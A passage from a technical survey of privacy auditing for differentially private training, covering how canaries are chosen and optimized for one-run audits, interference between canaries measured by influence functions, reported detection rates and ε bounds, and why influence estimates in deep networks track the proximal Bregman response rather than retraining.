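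Keinan and colleagues found an exception to this advice. They audited DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. Their canaries were artificial gradients, each affecting a single parameter, so two canaries interfered only if they affected the same parameter. With 1,000 parameters, a true ε of 2 and 100 guesses, the average lower bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. Adding many more canaries lowered the bound.

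The two results differ because Keinan and colleagues let the auditor abstain, whereas in the information-theory argument the auditor guesses on every canary. Suppose five canaries share a parameter and the auditor sees exactly how many of them the model trained on. On average, the number is 0 or 5 in one group out of 16, which reveals all five coin flips. An auditor with 200 such groups can expect to make about 60 guesses with certainty and can abstain on the rest. So some interference can be worthwhile if it allows enough more canaries. This may not hold for photographs, which affect many parameters at once.

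Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the auditor the true coin flip after each guess, and prove that the resulting bound on ε is still valid. The auditor can then use the revealed flips when guessing the remaining ones. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with a single training step, the ordinary bound fell beyond five canaries per parameter, but the bound from this adaptive method kept rising.

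Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, are more optimistic about single runs. They compare the audit to a vaccine trial, in which one person's vaccination also protects others. They estimate the average effect of inclusion by subtracting the mean score of the excluded canaries from that of the included ones. With n canaries, the error is at most of the order of

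1/√n + α√n + β√n

where α limits how much replacing one training point can change the expected loss on a new point, and β limits how much it can change the loss on another training point. For regularized convex models, α is about 1/N, where N is the size of the whole training set. With 1,000 canaries and 50,000 training points, the second term is then about fifty times smaller than the first. A model that fits all its training data perfectly has β = 0. In a test with linear regression on synthetic data, one run and many runs gave almost the same results.

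This doesn't contradict the other two papers, because an average effect is easier to measure than ε. Noise from other canaries largely cancels out in a mean over 1,000 scores, but it can still make individual guesses wrong. The average also describes each canary's effect when about half of the others are present, so near-duplicates lower it even if the estimate is perfect. In addition, Even and colleagues assume that the canaries are random draws from a population, whereas an auditor who selects unusual images may end up with several that resemble each other. The limit on α doesn't hold in general for deep networks, though it does for some smooth losses if training stops early.

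One-run audits can give weak results even without interference between canaries. For the Gaussian mechanism, the usual bound falls short of the true value even when each canary has its own coordinate and so doesn't interfere with the others, while a different statistical analysis of the same kind of guesses came close. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) shows that existing one-run audits of DP-SGD also lose information about how canary scores are distributed, because they turn each score into a yes-or-no guess.

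### From pairs to sets

Checking every pair of points does not always show that a whole set is independent. In least squares it does if all the pairs are exactly orthogonal, as shown earlier. With real images, the cross-influences are small but not zero, and they may add up across the nearly 500,000 pairs in a set of 1,000 canaries.

Summing all the entries of a group's influence matrix estimates how much removing the whole group would change the group's total loss. For 1,000 canaries, the matrix has 1,000 self-influences and 999,000 cross-influences. If the average cross-influence is only a thousandth of the average self-influence, the cross-influences contribute about as much to the total as the self-influences. A rule based only on each canary's largest cross-influence would not account for this combined effect.

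The total can also be misleading, because positive and negative values cancel. The sum of the squared cross-influences on each canary measures interference better, since it determines the noise in that canary's score. An auditor who has already computed the matrix can calculate this sum with almost no extra computation. But the cross-influences must be precise, because compressing the gradients can add noise as large as the real overlap in the example above.

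Even a perfect influence matrix describes only small changes to the model trained on all the data. As a group of points is removed, the curvature changes and the remaining members of the group gain influence. By Hu and colleagues' formula for identical copies, removing ten with a leverage of 0.09 each changes a prediction 91 times as much as removing one, whereas adding their separate effects would give ten times.

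Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how accurate the estimates are. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and, for each dataset, removed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. They chose many groups whose members were similar, for example in their features or gradients, to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The estimated and actual effects still had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small, often by a lot.

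Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlations were so high. Their upper limit for a group's effect on its own loss is even looser than the earlier one for copies of a single point. If the largest curvature from the data is ten times the strength of the penalty, a full Newton step can give up to about 66 times the influence estimate, which allows almost any ranking. There is no such limit for the effect of a group of different points on a prediction. They constructed artificial data in which the estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs, and showed that a group with an estimated influence of zero can have a large effect.

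Their results give some reason to trust rankings of groups on real data, but an auditor also needs the interference from the other canaries to be small compared with each canary's own effect. The estimates also tend to be too low for the groups whose members overlap most. All of their experiments used convex models, and they left open whether the correlations hold for neural networks.

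## Choosing a set of points that are memorable and independent

Dagréou and colleagues pick canaries from the training data one at a time, using a rule based on self-influence and cross-influence. They then adjust the pixels of the selected images to make the images easier to detect. An earlier version of their paper, *Detectability in Diversity* (Dagréou and Bellet, 2026), uses the same rule but has much higher detection rates, mainly because the audited network was trained differently.

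### The selection rule

The rule looks for a set C of canaries that each affect their own loss much more than the loss on any other canary. The objective adds up one ratio for each canary z in the set:

f(C) = sum over z in C of I(z, z) / max I(z′, z)

The maximum is over all the other canaries z′ in C. A ratio of 10 means that removing z raises the loss on z ten times as much as it raises the loss on the most affected other canary.

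I(z′, z) is the effect of z on another canary z′, but the noise in the score of z comes from the effects of the other canaries on z. The influence formula gives the same value in both directions, though exact leave-one-out effects can differ.

There are more than 10^2000 ways to choose 1,000 images from 50,000, so nobody can try them all. Dagréou and colleagues use a greedy rule instead:

1. Compute the self-influence of every training point and keep the p highest as candidates.
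2. Start the set with the candidate that has the highest self-influence.
3. For each remaining candidate, divide its self-influence by its largest cross-influence with the points already in the set.
4. Add the candidate with the highest ratio, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set has m points.

Once the auditor has the table of influences, choosing the points takes very little computation. The software can store each candidate's largest cross-influence so far and update it after every pick. With 10,000 candidates and 1,000 canaries, that is about 10 million comparisons.

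The first step, preselection, is important because the ratio of self-influence to cross-influence does not depend on the size of the effects. Two points with self-influences of 0.01 and a cross-influence of 0.0001 both have a ratio of 100. Two points with self-influences of 10 and a cross-influence of 1 both have a ratio of 10. Without preselection, the first pair would be chosen over the second, although training on either of its points changes almost nothing and an auditor could not detect it.

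p therefore sets the balance between memorability and low overlap. If p equals m, the rule returns the m highest-scoring points regardless of overlap. If p is the size of the whole dataset, low overlap matters much more than memorability. Dagréou and colleagues use p = 10,000, the top fifth of CIFAR-10.

### An example with four points

Suppose an auditor wants three canaries out of four candidates with these influences:

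| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A, B and C have the three highest self-influences, but A and B overlap heavily, so the objective for this set is only 10/8 + 9/8 + 6/2 ≈ 5.4.

The greedy rule starts with A. The ratios are then 9/8 = 1.1 for B, 6/2 = 3 for C and 5/0.5 = 10 for D, so it adds D. In the next round, B still has a ratio of 1.1 because of its overlap with A. C's largest cross-influence is now 3, with D, so its ratio falls to 2 and the rule adds C. The objective for A, D and C is 10/2 + 5/3 + 6/3 = 8.7.

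The best set is B, C and D, with 9/1 + 6/3 + 5/3 = 12.7. A and B are near-duplicates, so only one of them should be in the set, and B overlaps less with C. The greedy rule picks A first because 10 is more than 9, and never removes it. Starting with B, it would have added C and then D, which gives the best set. Trying several starting points would be an easy improvement, since computing the table takes most of the computation.

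How much would the auditor lose by using the greedy set? In the previous section, each other canary's coin flip added a variance of a quarter of the squared cross-influence to a canary's score. Dividing each self-influence by the standard deviation of this noise gives:

| Set | Objective | Self-influence divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (highest scorers) | 5.4 | A 2.4, B 2.2, C 5.4 |
| A, C, D (greedy) | 8.7 | A 9.7, C 3.3, D 3.3 |
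| B, C, D (best) | 12.7 | B 12.7, C 3.8, D 3.2 |

The greedy set is clearly better than the three highest scorers, because its weakest canary stands out from the noise by a factor of 3.3 instead of 2.2. The set with the highest objective is hardly any better than the greedy one, because most of its gain comes from replacing A, which is already very easy to detect, with B, which is even easier. The objective is a sum of ratios, so one very high ratio can outweigh mediocre ones.

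### Why the greedy rule has no guarantee

For some problems, a greedy rule provably finds a solution close to the best one. The usual condition is submodularity, which means that adding a point to a set never raises the objective more than adding it to a subset of that set. If adding points also never lowers the objective, the greedy solution reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

The objective f meets neither condition. In the example, the set of A and D has an objective of 10/0.5 + 5/0.5 = 30, and adding C lowers it by 21.3 to 8.7. If B is already in the set, adding C lowers the objective only from 7.4 to 6.0. If f were submodular, the drop would be at least as large in the larger set. Dagréou and Bellet note that f is not submodular and that they know of no efficient algorithm with a guarantee for it.

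The greedy step also uses only the new point's ratio. In the example, adding C gives C a ratio of 2 but lowers A's ratio from 20 to 5 and D's from 10 to 1.7.

The greedy result can be worse than the best one by any factor. Suppose points P, Q and R have self-influences of 10, 9 and 9, and the cross-influence is 1 between P and either of the others but 0.001 between Q and R. If the auditor wants two canaries, the greedy rule starts with P and reaches a ratio of (10 + 9)/1 = 19, while Q and R give (9 + 9)/0.001 = 18,000. A smaller cross-influence between Q and R would widen the gap. But P and Q would still be good canaries, because a cross-influence of 1 is small next to self-influences of 10 and 9. The greedy rule's lack of a guarantee is therefore less of a problem than the ratio's sensitivity to differences between cross-influences that are already small.

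### Cross-influences near or below zero

The ratio grows without limit as the largest cross-influence approaches zero, however small the self-influence, and is undefined at zero. A candidate with a self-influence of 1 and a largest cross-influence of 0.001 has a ratio of 1,000. One with a self-influence of 10 and a largest cross-influence of 0.1 has a ratio of only 100, though it is ten times as detectable and its largest cross-influence is just 1% of its self-influence. The difference between 0.001 and 0.1 may come entirely from error in the approximate Hessian.

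This is worst for the second canary, because each candidate then has only one cross-influence, the one with the first canary. If the cross-influences of the 9,999 remaining candidates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the smallest positive one will be around 0.0002, and the second canary will be more or less whichever candidate's value is closest to zero. After a few hundred picks, each candidate's maximum is taken over hundreds of cross-influences and is rarely so small.

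Negative values cause a different problem, because the published rule uses the largest cross-influence and not the largest absolute value. Here are four candidates with the same self-influence and their cross-influences with two canaries already in the set:

| Candidate | Self-influence | Cross-influences | Published ratio | Ratio with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | −8 and 0.1 | 100 | 1.25 |
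| F | 10 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| G | 10 | −5 and −6 | −2 | 1.7 |
| H | 10 | −0.01 and −0.02 | −1,000 | 500 |

The published rule ranks the points E, F, G, H, while using absolute values gives H, F, G, E. The published rule puts E first even though one of the canaries affects E nearly as strongly as E affects itself, and it puts H last even though H is almost independent of both canaries.

Candidates like H stop being a problem as the set grows, because a single positive cross-influence makes the ratio positive. If the signs were random, the chance of ten cross-influences all being negative would be one in 1,024. Candidates like E become more common, because a larger set contains more canaries that could have a strong negative cross-influence with them. The similar cats labelled "cat" and "chair" in the previous section are such a pair. They add as much noise to each other's scores as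 a pair with a positive cross-influence of the same size. The preselection makes such pairs more likely, since images with high self-influence are often mislabelled or ambiguous.

Taking absolute values would fix the sign. Adding a small constant to the denominator, about as large as the typical error in a cross-influence, would stop tiny values from dominating. An auditor could also replace the maximum with the square root of the sum of squared cross-influences, which is proportional to the noise and accounts for many weak overlaps.

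### Refining the selected images

The selected canaries are still ordinary images from the training set, so they suit an auditor who wants to know how much a model reveals about its actual training data. A differential privacy guarantee, however, covers every possible example, and the worst case may not be in the dataset.

Dagréou and colleagues therefore treat the selected images as a starting point and optimize their pixels, keeping the labels fixed. They call the full method IBIS. It is a bilevel optimization, which means that one optimization problem contains another. Each change to the pixels changes the model that training would produce, and that model determines how detectable the canaries are. In the version by Dagréou and Bellet, the quantity to minimize is

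the sum over all canaries of [loss with the canaries in training − loss without them] + λ · the sum over all pairs of (φ(z) · φ(z′))²

where φ(z) is the list of features that a network trained without the canaries computes for z, and λ sets the strength of the second part, the orthogonality penalty.

The first part compares a model trained on all 1,000 canaries with a model trained on none. An audit trains on a random half, so averaging over many random halves would be more accurate, but it would require many more trainings. Comparing all with none works only if the canaries don't interfere with each other. Two identical canaries would both have a low loss if both were in the training data and a high loss if neither were, so they would score as highly on the first part as two independent ones. The penalty therefore has to prevent interference. It uses the ordinary dot product of the features,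 but independence in least squares depends on K⁻¹, so the penalty only roughly approximates the orthogonality test.

IBIS trains the network three times: once to compute the influences, once without the canaries and once with them. It then updates the third model in small steps as the pixels change. Many of the resulting images look like degraded versions of the originals, but some are unrecognizable.

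### Other ways to make canaries

Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, don't use influence functions at all. They start with 1,000 random training images and repeat three steps 500 times:

1. Split the canaries into two random halves, and train a small network called ResNet-9 from scratch on the ordinary data plus one half.
2. Subtract the loss on the left-out half from the loss on the included half.
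3. Differentiate this gap with respect to every pixel of the canaries, through the whole training run, and change the pixels to make the included half's loss lower relative to the other's.

A gradient taken through training in this way is called a metagradient. The method has no explicit penalty for similar canaries, but the random splits discourage them. If two near-duplicates land in different halves, the left-out one also has a low loss, which narrows the gap. The finished canaries look like random shapes and patterns.

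The 500 training runs take 96 to 120 hours on one A100 GPU. Boglioni and colleagues argue that this is practical because an auditor needs to do it only once per dataset and can reuse the canaries for other networks and privacy levels. Dagréou and Bellet needed 2.5 hours for 1,000 canaries with the same small network. On WRN-16-4 they needed about 1.5 hours, including 13 minutes for the influence-based selection.

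*OptiFluence* (Yaghini, Aerni and colleagues, 2026) also uses influence to find a good starting point and then optimizes it, but it produces a single canary. On four image datasets, including one of skin lesion photographs, attackers detected its canaries with near-perfect accuracy. Canaries designed for one model worked equally well on larger ones, so a regulator could design them once and use them to audit many systems. An audit with only one canary needs many training runs, and Dagréou and Bellet think it is unclear how to extend the method to a one-run audit.

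Text is harder to optimize than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write the canaries. They prompt the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to produce text similar to a collection of company emails, and raise the sampling temperature so that it chooses unlikely words more often. They expect the results to be high-influence outliers, but their method doesn't compute influence scores.

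How unusual the text should be depends on the model. When Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned more parameters, the most memorable canaries were more random. Synthetic canaries also contain no private information, so an auditor can inspect them freely. An auditor who instead selects canaries from hospital records has to look at the records of the most unusual patients and leave about half of them out of training.

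### Detection rates without privacy protection

Dagréou and colleagues tested IBIS on WRN-16-4 with 1,000 canaries selected from 10,000 candidates. They made five sets of canaries and trained the network three times with each, for a total of 15 runs. The comparisons were random training images and random images with wrong labels. The true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate were:

| Canaries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
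|---|---|---|
| IBIS | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Random images | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Out of about 500 included canaries, IBIS detects roughly 45 more than mislabelling on CIFAR-10, but only 10 more on CIFAR-100. Chance changes the detection rate in a single run by about 0.02, or 10 canaries, which is as large as the difference on CIFAR-100. Changing labels at random takes no computation, so it is hard to justify more than an hour of optimization on CIFAR-100.

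Mislabelled images work well as canaries because the auditor's threshold depends on the 25 or so left-out canaries with the lowest loss. If the canaries are ordinary photographs, these are easy images, so an included canary can hardly have a lower loss. Left-out mislabelled images have a high loss, so included ones are easier to tell apart from them.

The training method affected the detection rate more than the choice of canaries did. The main experiments used data augmentation (random changes to the images during training), and the final model was a moving average of the parameters from different steps. When Dagréou and colleagues turned both off, the detection rate was 1.00 for both IBIS and mislabelled images. The network probably memorizes images more easily when their pixels are the same in every pass.

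Dagréou and Bellet had similarly high rates in the earlier version, which also includes metagradient canaries and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). These are averages over six runs on CIFAR-10:

| Canaries | WRN-16-4 | Small CNN |
|---|---|---|
| IBIS, made with the audited network | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| IBIS, made with ResNet-9 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| IBIS without the penalty, made with the audited network | 0.32 | 0.13 |
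| Metagradient, made with ResNet-9 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Random images | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When both use ResNet-9, IBIS and metagradient canaries do about equally well on WRN-16-4, and metagradient canaries do better on the small CNN. IBIS does better only if it can use the same architecture as the audited model. This is realistic for a company auditing its own model, but an outside auditor may not know the architecture.

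The results for mislabelled images average 0.86 but vary widely. The median is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.34, which would fit five runs at 1.00 and one at about 0.16. A one-run audit with mislabelled images may therefore occasionally miss most of the leakage.

Removing the penalty lowers the rate on WRN-16-4 from 1.00 to 0.32. Random mislabelled images reach 0.86 without any protection against overlap, so interference between randomly chosen images can't be a serious obstacle in this setting. A more likely explanation for the drop is that refinement without the penalty makes the canaries more alike than they were at the start, because its objective scores duplicates as good canaries.

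### How much the selection contributes

In an ablation, Dagréou and colleagues remove parts of IBIS to see what each contributes. The detection rate is 0.11 for the weakest variant and 0.31 for the full method. They also measure interference directly, as the change in a canary's score when other canaries are included or left out. This is useful because a higher detection rate could come entirely from more memorable canaries.

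The final version tests the influence-based selection only as a starting point for refinement, so an auditor can't learn from its detection rates how well the selected images would work unchanged. The earlier version also tests the images without refinement, but reports the results only in a plot. The selected images were easier to detect than random ones, and refinement worked better when it started from them.

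However, a random start is a weak comparison because most random images are easy, so almost any rule that favors difficult images would do better. A better comparison would be the 1,000 images with the highest self-influence, ignoring cross-influence. If these did just as well, the table of 100 million influences would be unnecessary. Choosing the images with the highest loss would be even simpler, and for CIFAR-100, images could also be chosen using Feldman and Zhang's published memorization scores.

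Dagréou and colleagues also don't check their influence scores against retraining. The scores might improve detection just by finding atypical images, so a better detection rate after selection doesn't show that they estimate leave-one-out effects correctly. The random-subset method of Meeus and colleagues would make this check practical. At about eight minutes per training run, 1,000 copies of WRN-16-4 would take around 130 GPU hours. The same models could be used to test whether pairs with a low estimated cross-influence are independent.

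### Audits of differentially private training

All these canaries are much harder to detect if the network trains with DP-SGD. Dagréou and colleagues obtained only weak lower bounds on ε in this setting. The numbers from Dagréou and Bellet, again for WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10, give an idea of the size of the gap:

| Proven ε | IBIS | IBIS without the penalty | Metagradient | Mislabelled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
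| 10 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

If the proven guarantee were exact, a perfect audit would match the first column. The results also vary a lot between runs. For example, the 0.99 has a standard deviation of 0.62, so most differences within a row could be due to chance.

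At ε = 10, the penalty seems to hurt, possibly because the noise in DP-SGD hides far more of a canary's effect than the other canaries do. If so, reducing overlap would not make up for the lost memorability.

Boglioni and colleagues ran larger tests on private training, with four datasets and five runs each. They used two auditing procedures. One is the procedure of Steinke and colleagues. The other puts the canaries in pairs, trains on one canary from each pair, and has the auditor guess which one it was. With pairs and a proven ε of 8, the average lower bounds were:

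| Canaries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metagradient | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gradient Max | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mislabelled | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, mislabelled images are worse than random ones, although they are better when the network is trained without differential privacy. DP-SGD probably prevents the network from learning most of the wrong labels, so including those images in the training data makes little difference.

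A reviewer of the paper suggested Gradient Max, which trains one ordinary network and then changes images to make their loss gradients as long as possible. This maximizes self-influence without the Hessian, which is the squared length of the gradient, but does not account for overlap between images. Gradient Max still beat the metagradient canaries on CIFAR-10, and it needs one trained network instead of 500. Long gradients may be especially useful against DP-SGD, which limits the length of each example's gradient, because an example below the limit affects the model less than it could.

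Gradient Max is less reliable with other networks. Boglioni and colleagues also audited a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which they had pretrained on public images and then fine-tuned privately. Metagradient canaries gave a bound of 1.74, random images 0.29 and Gradient Max 0.21.

Small bounds in these experiments may not reflect real leakage. With the procedure of Steinke and colleagues, random MNIST images gave a bound of about 0.2 at every privacy level from ε = 8 to ε = 1, but a bound caused by leakage should have fallen as the privacy protection became stronger. Boglioni and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, which can be positive even if the guesses are no better than chance. With pairs, the bounds for the same kind of canary were 0.02 or lower, so those results are easier to interpret.

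They also tested ClipBKD, an older method that constructs a single canary for audits with many runs. They adapted it to produce 1,000 canaries, got a bound of only 0.27 on CIFAR-10, and concluded that it doesn't suit one-run audits. The test may have been unfair, because they describe ClipBKD as using the directions in which the data vary most, while according to Dagréou and Bellet it uses the direction in which the data vary least. In linear regression, a canary of a given length has the highest leverage in the direction of least variation, so the directions of most variation would be the worst ones to use.

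### One canary and many runs

For comparison, Dagréou and colleagues ran an audit with many training runs on a single *OptiFluence* canary. Its detection rate was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for IBIS in one run, but it took 1,288 training runs and 167.5 GPU hours. Making the IBIS canaries took 1.2 hours, and the audit needs only one more training run.

Interference explains only part of the difference between 0.72 and 0.31. The audit with many runs uses the best canary the method could find, while the one-run audit averages across 1,000 canaries, including the weaker ones. The audit with many runs also compares its canary only with itself, so its threshold fits that canary exactly. In the one-run audit, all canaries share one threshold, even though some have naturally higher losses.

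An auditor could repeat the one-run audit with a random 100 of the 1,000 canaries to estimate the share due to interference without a thousand runs. If the detection rate for those 100 is higher than it was in the full audit, the other 900 were interfering with them.

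## Why the Hessian formula changes meaning in non-convex networks

The influence formula gives a value for any trained network, even though deep networks violate its assumptions. That value estimates the effect of retraining without a given training point if the model is convex, but it estimates something else in a deep network. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

### Many minima

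The derivation follows a minimum of the loss as the weight on one training point falls to zero. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the formula also works for a non-convex loss with several minima, provided each is strictly lower than every point immediately around it. In that case, the formula predicts how the minimum that training found will shift.

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version that needs only an invertible Hessian. If the trained parameters are a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the loss without the training point has a stationary point nearby, and the formula gives the first-order step towards it.

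But retraining from random parameters could end in a different dip, as with the two-dip curve in the first section, even if the formula correctly predicts how the original dip shifts.

Landing in another valley is sometimes harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not the predictions. The change of valley matters when the two valleys give different predictions for the point in question. This seems most likely for unusual images, which are the ones an auditor wants to find.

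### Flat directions

The formula also needs the Hessian's inverse, which doesn't exist if the loss is flat in some direction. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that networks with more parameters than they need have many directions with zero or near-zero curvature.

In a ten-class classifier, each training image adds at most nine directions of curvature to the Gauss-Newton Hessian, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 therefore add at most 450,000. WRN-16-4 has 2.7 million parameters, so at least 2.25 million directions are completely flat.

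Schioppa and colleagues suggest holding the parameters fixed along the flat directions and applying the formula to the rest, which the Arnoldi method does approximately. This makes the inverse well defined, but it can make cross-influence useless. For example, a two-parameter least-squares model might have two training points with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and the same label, 1. Although the points are nearly identical, each has a leverage of 1 and their cross-leverage is exactly 0, so the formula gives neither any influence on the other. This happens because the model has enough parameters to fit each point separately.

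In fact, each point almost completely hides the other's influence. When gradient descent starts from zero, the prediction for the first point is 0.99 after training on only the second, and 0 after training on neither.

The same problem affects any network in which the output gradients of different training points are linearly independent. Without damping, the Gauss-Newton formula gives a cross-influence of zero for every pair. Any overlap an auditor sees in such a network comes from damping or from approximations to the matrix. In the two-point example, a damping of 0.1 raises the pair's normalized score from 0 to 0.9, which is much closer to the truth. Damping penalizes large changes to the parameters, and gradient descent from a small starting point also tends to find solutions with small parameters.

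In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025) sample many parameter settings around the trained ones and measure how the losses on two points vary together, which avoids inverting the Hessian.

### Negative curvature

If a point's gradient is 0.1 along a direction of curvature −0.01 and zero in every other direction, its self-influence is 0.1²/(−0.01) = −1. Taken literally, this value means that removing the point would lower its own loss by 1. As shown earlier, this is impossible if both the original and the retrained model reach the lowest possible training loss.

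The formula goes wrong because it tracks a stationary point, which here is a maximum of the training loss. Removing the training point leaves a slope of −0.1 and moves the maximum 10 units in the negative direction, where the loss on the removed point is lower. Gradient descent would move in the positive direction instead, and the loss on the removed point would rise.

Damping can make the curvature positive, but a network may need a lot of it. In a ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the penalty on large parameters was around 0.0001. A damping of 5.01 would be just enough, but it would raise the curvature in that direction to only 0.01, while raising a curvature of 1 to 6.01. Because the influence formula divides by curvature, the direction that originally had negative curvature would then dominate the scores.

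*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) therefore recommends the Gauss-Newton Hessian with damping, which is always invertible. The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so the scores describe a simplified model around the trained parameters.

### Early stopping and memorized labels

People rarely train networks to a minimum. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. As noted in the derivation, such extra training moves the parameters even if no training point is removed.

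In practice, people compute the gradients and curvature at whatever parameters training produced. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes this practice and also averages scores over networks trained from different seeds, so the scores depend less on a single run.

Training for longer creates the opposite problem. A network that has memorized a wrong label has almost no gradient on it, like point C in the regression example. If the output gradients are linearly independent and there is no damping, every point has leverage 1, and the earlier formula h(1 − q)/q gives a self-influence of 0.001 for a label with probability 99.9%. But if the network would give the label a probability of 1% without training on it, removing the point would raise the loss on that point by 4.6.

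### Five gaps between the estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues measured how much each of these problems contributes. They begin with a network retrained from scratch without one point and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence estimate:

1. They retrain from the trained parameters instead of from the original random ones. The difference this makes is the warm-start gap.
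2. They add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, because damping has the same effect as such a penalty. This gives the proximity gap.
3. They replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimize, so that further training changes nothing unless a point is removed. This gives the non-convergence gap.
4. They replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation and the losses with quadratic or linear ones, which gives the linearization error.
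5. They solve the resulting equation approximately, for example with LiSSA, which gives the solver error.

The result of the third step is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θₛ for the parameters where training stopped, f(θ, x) for the network's output on an input x, and z′ for the removed point. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z′; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

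The first term keeps the predictions on all n training points close to what they were. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output y lies above the tangent line at the old output yₛ:

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

For the loss ½(y − label)², the divergence is ½(y − yₛ)². For a classifier, minimizing it amounts to training on the old model's predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. Common losses are convex in the output, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero at θₛ.

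The second term rewards a higher loss on z′, which pushes the model to undo what it learned from that point. The third term, with damping λ, keeps the parameters close to θₛ.

We can follow all five steps in the one-parameter model with the data 0, 1, 2 and 9. Suppose training stopped at θ = 4, before reaching the minimum at 3. Someone wants to remove the 9, with a damping of 1 added to the total curvature of 4, and the solver covers only 90% of the step:

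| Calculation | Resulting θ | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 1 | |
| Retraining from θ = 4 | 1 | 0 (warm-start gap) |
| With a penalty for moving | 1.75 | 0.75 (proximity gap) |
| PBRF | 2.75 | 1 (non-convergence gap) |
| Linearized PBRF | 3 | 0.25 (linearization error) |
| Unfinished solver | 3.1 | 0.1 (solver error) |

The warm-start gap is zero because this loss has only one minimum. A network can have a large gap even without separate valleys. Suppose a canary is the only training point that affects some parameter b. The parameter starts at 0, and the model fits the canary's label when b = 2. Training from scratch without the canary leaves b at 0. If training instead continues from the trained model after the canary is removed, b stays at 2 because no remaining point has a gradient on it, and the label stays memorized. The PBRF also leaves b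 at 2.

### What happened in twenty deletions per network

For each network, Bae and colleagues picked 20 training points at random and removed them one at a time. They retrained from scratch for 1.5 times the original number of passes over the data, with the same starting parameters and, at first, the same order of examples. Runs that started from the trained parameters lasted half the original number of passes.

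They measured each gap as the distance between the outputs of two networks, averaged over the training set:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumour data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
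| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

They also compared the predicted change in the loss on test images with the actual change. These are the Pearson correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
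| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates are almost useless for predicting the results of retraining here, but they match the PBRF well. The individual correlations with retraining are very uncertain. With 20 deletions, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero, and the paper's appendix gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same comparison.

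Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, and they reject earlier claims that influence functions are fragile. Some agreement is expected, because they constructed the PBRF so that the influence estimate would be its first-order approximation. The experiment shows that this approximation is accurate for the removal of a random training point.

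Bae and colleagues found that linearization error is tiny, but this may not hold for a memorized point. In least squares without damping, if training has reached the minimum, the PBRF is exactly the model retrained without the point. For point C in the regression example, the PBRF gives the full increase in loss of 2, while the influence estimate is 0.0004, and the whole shortfall is linearization error.

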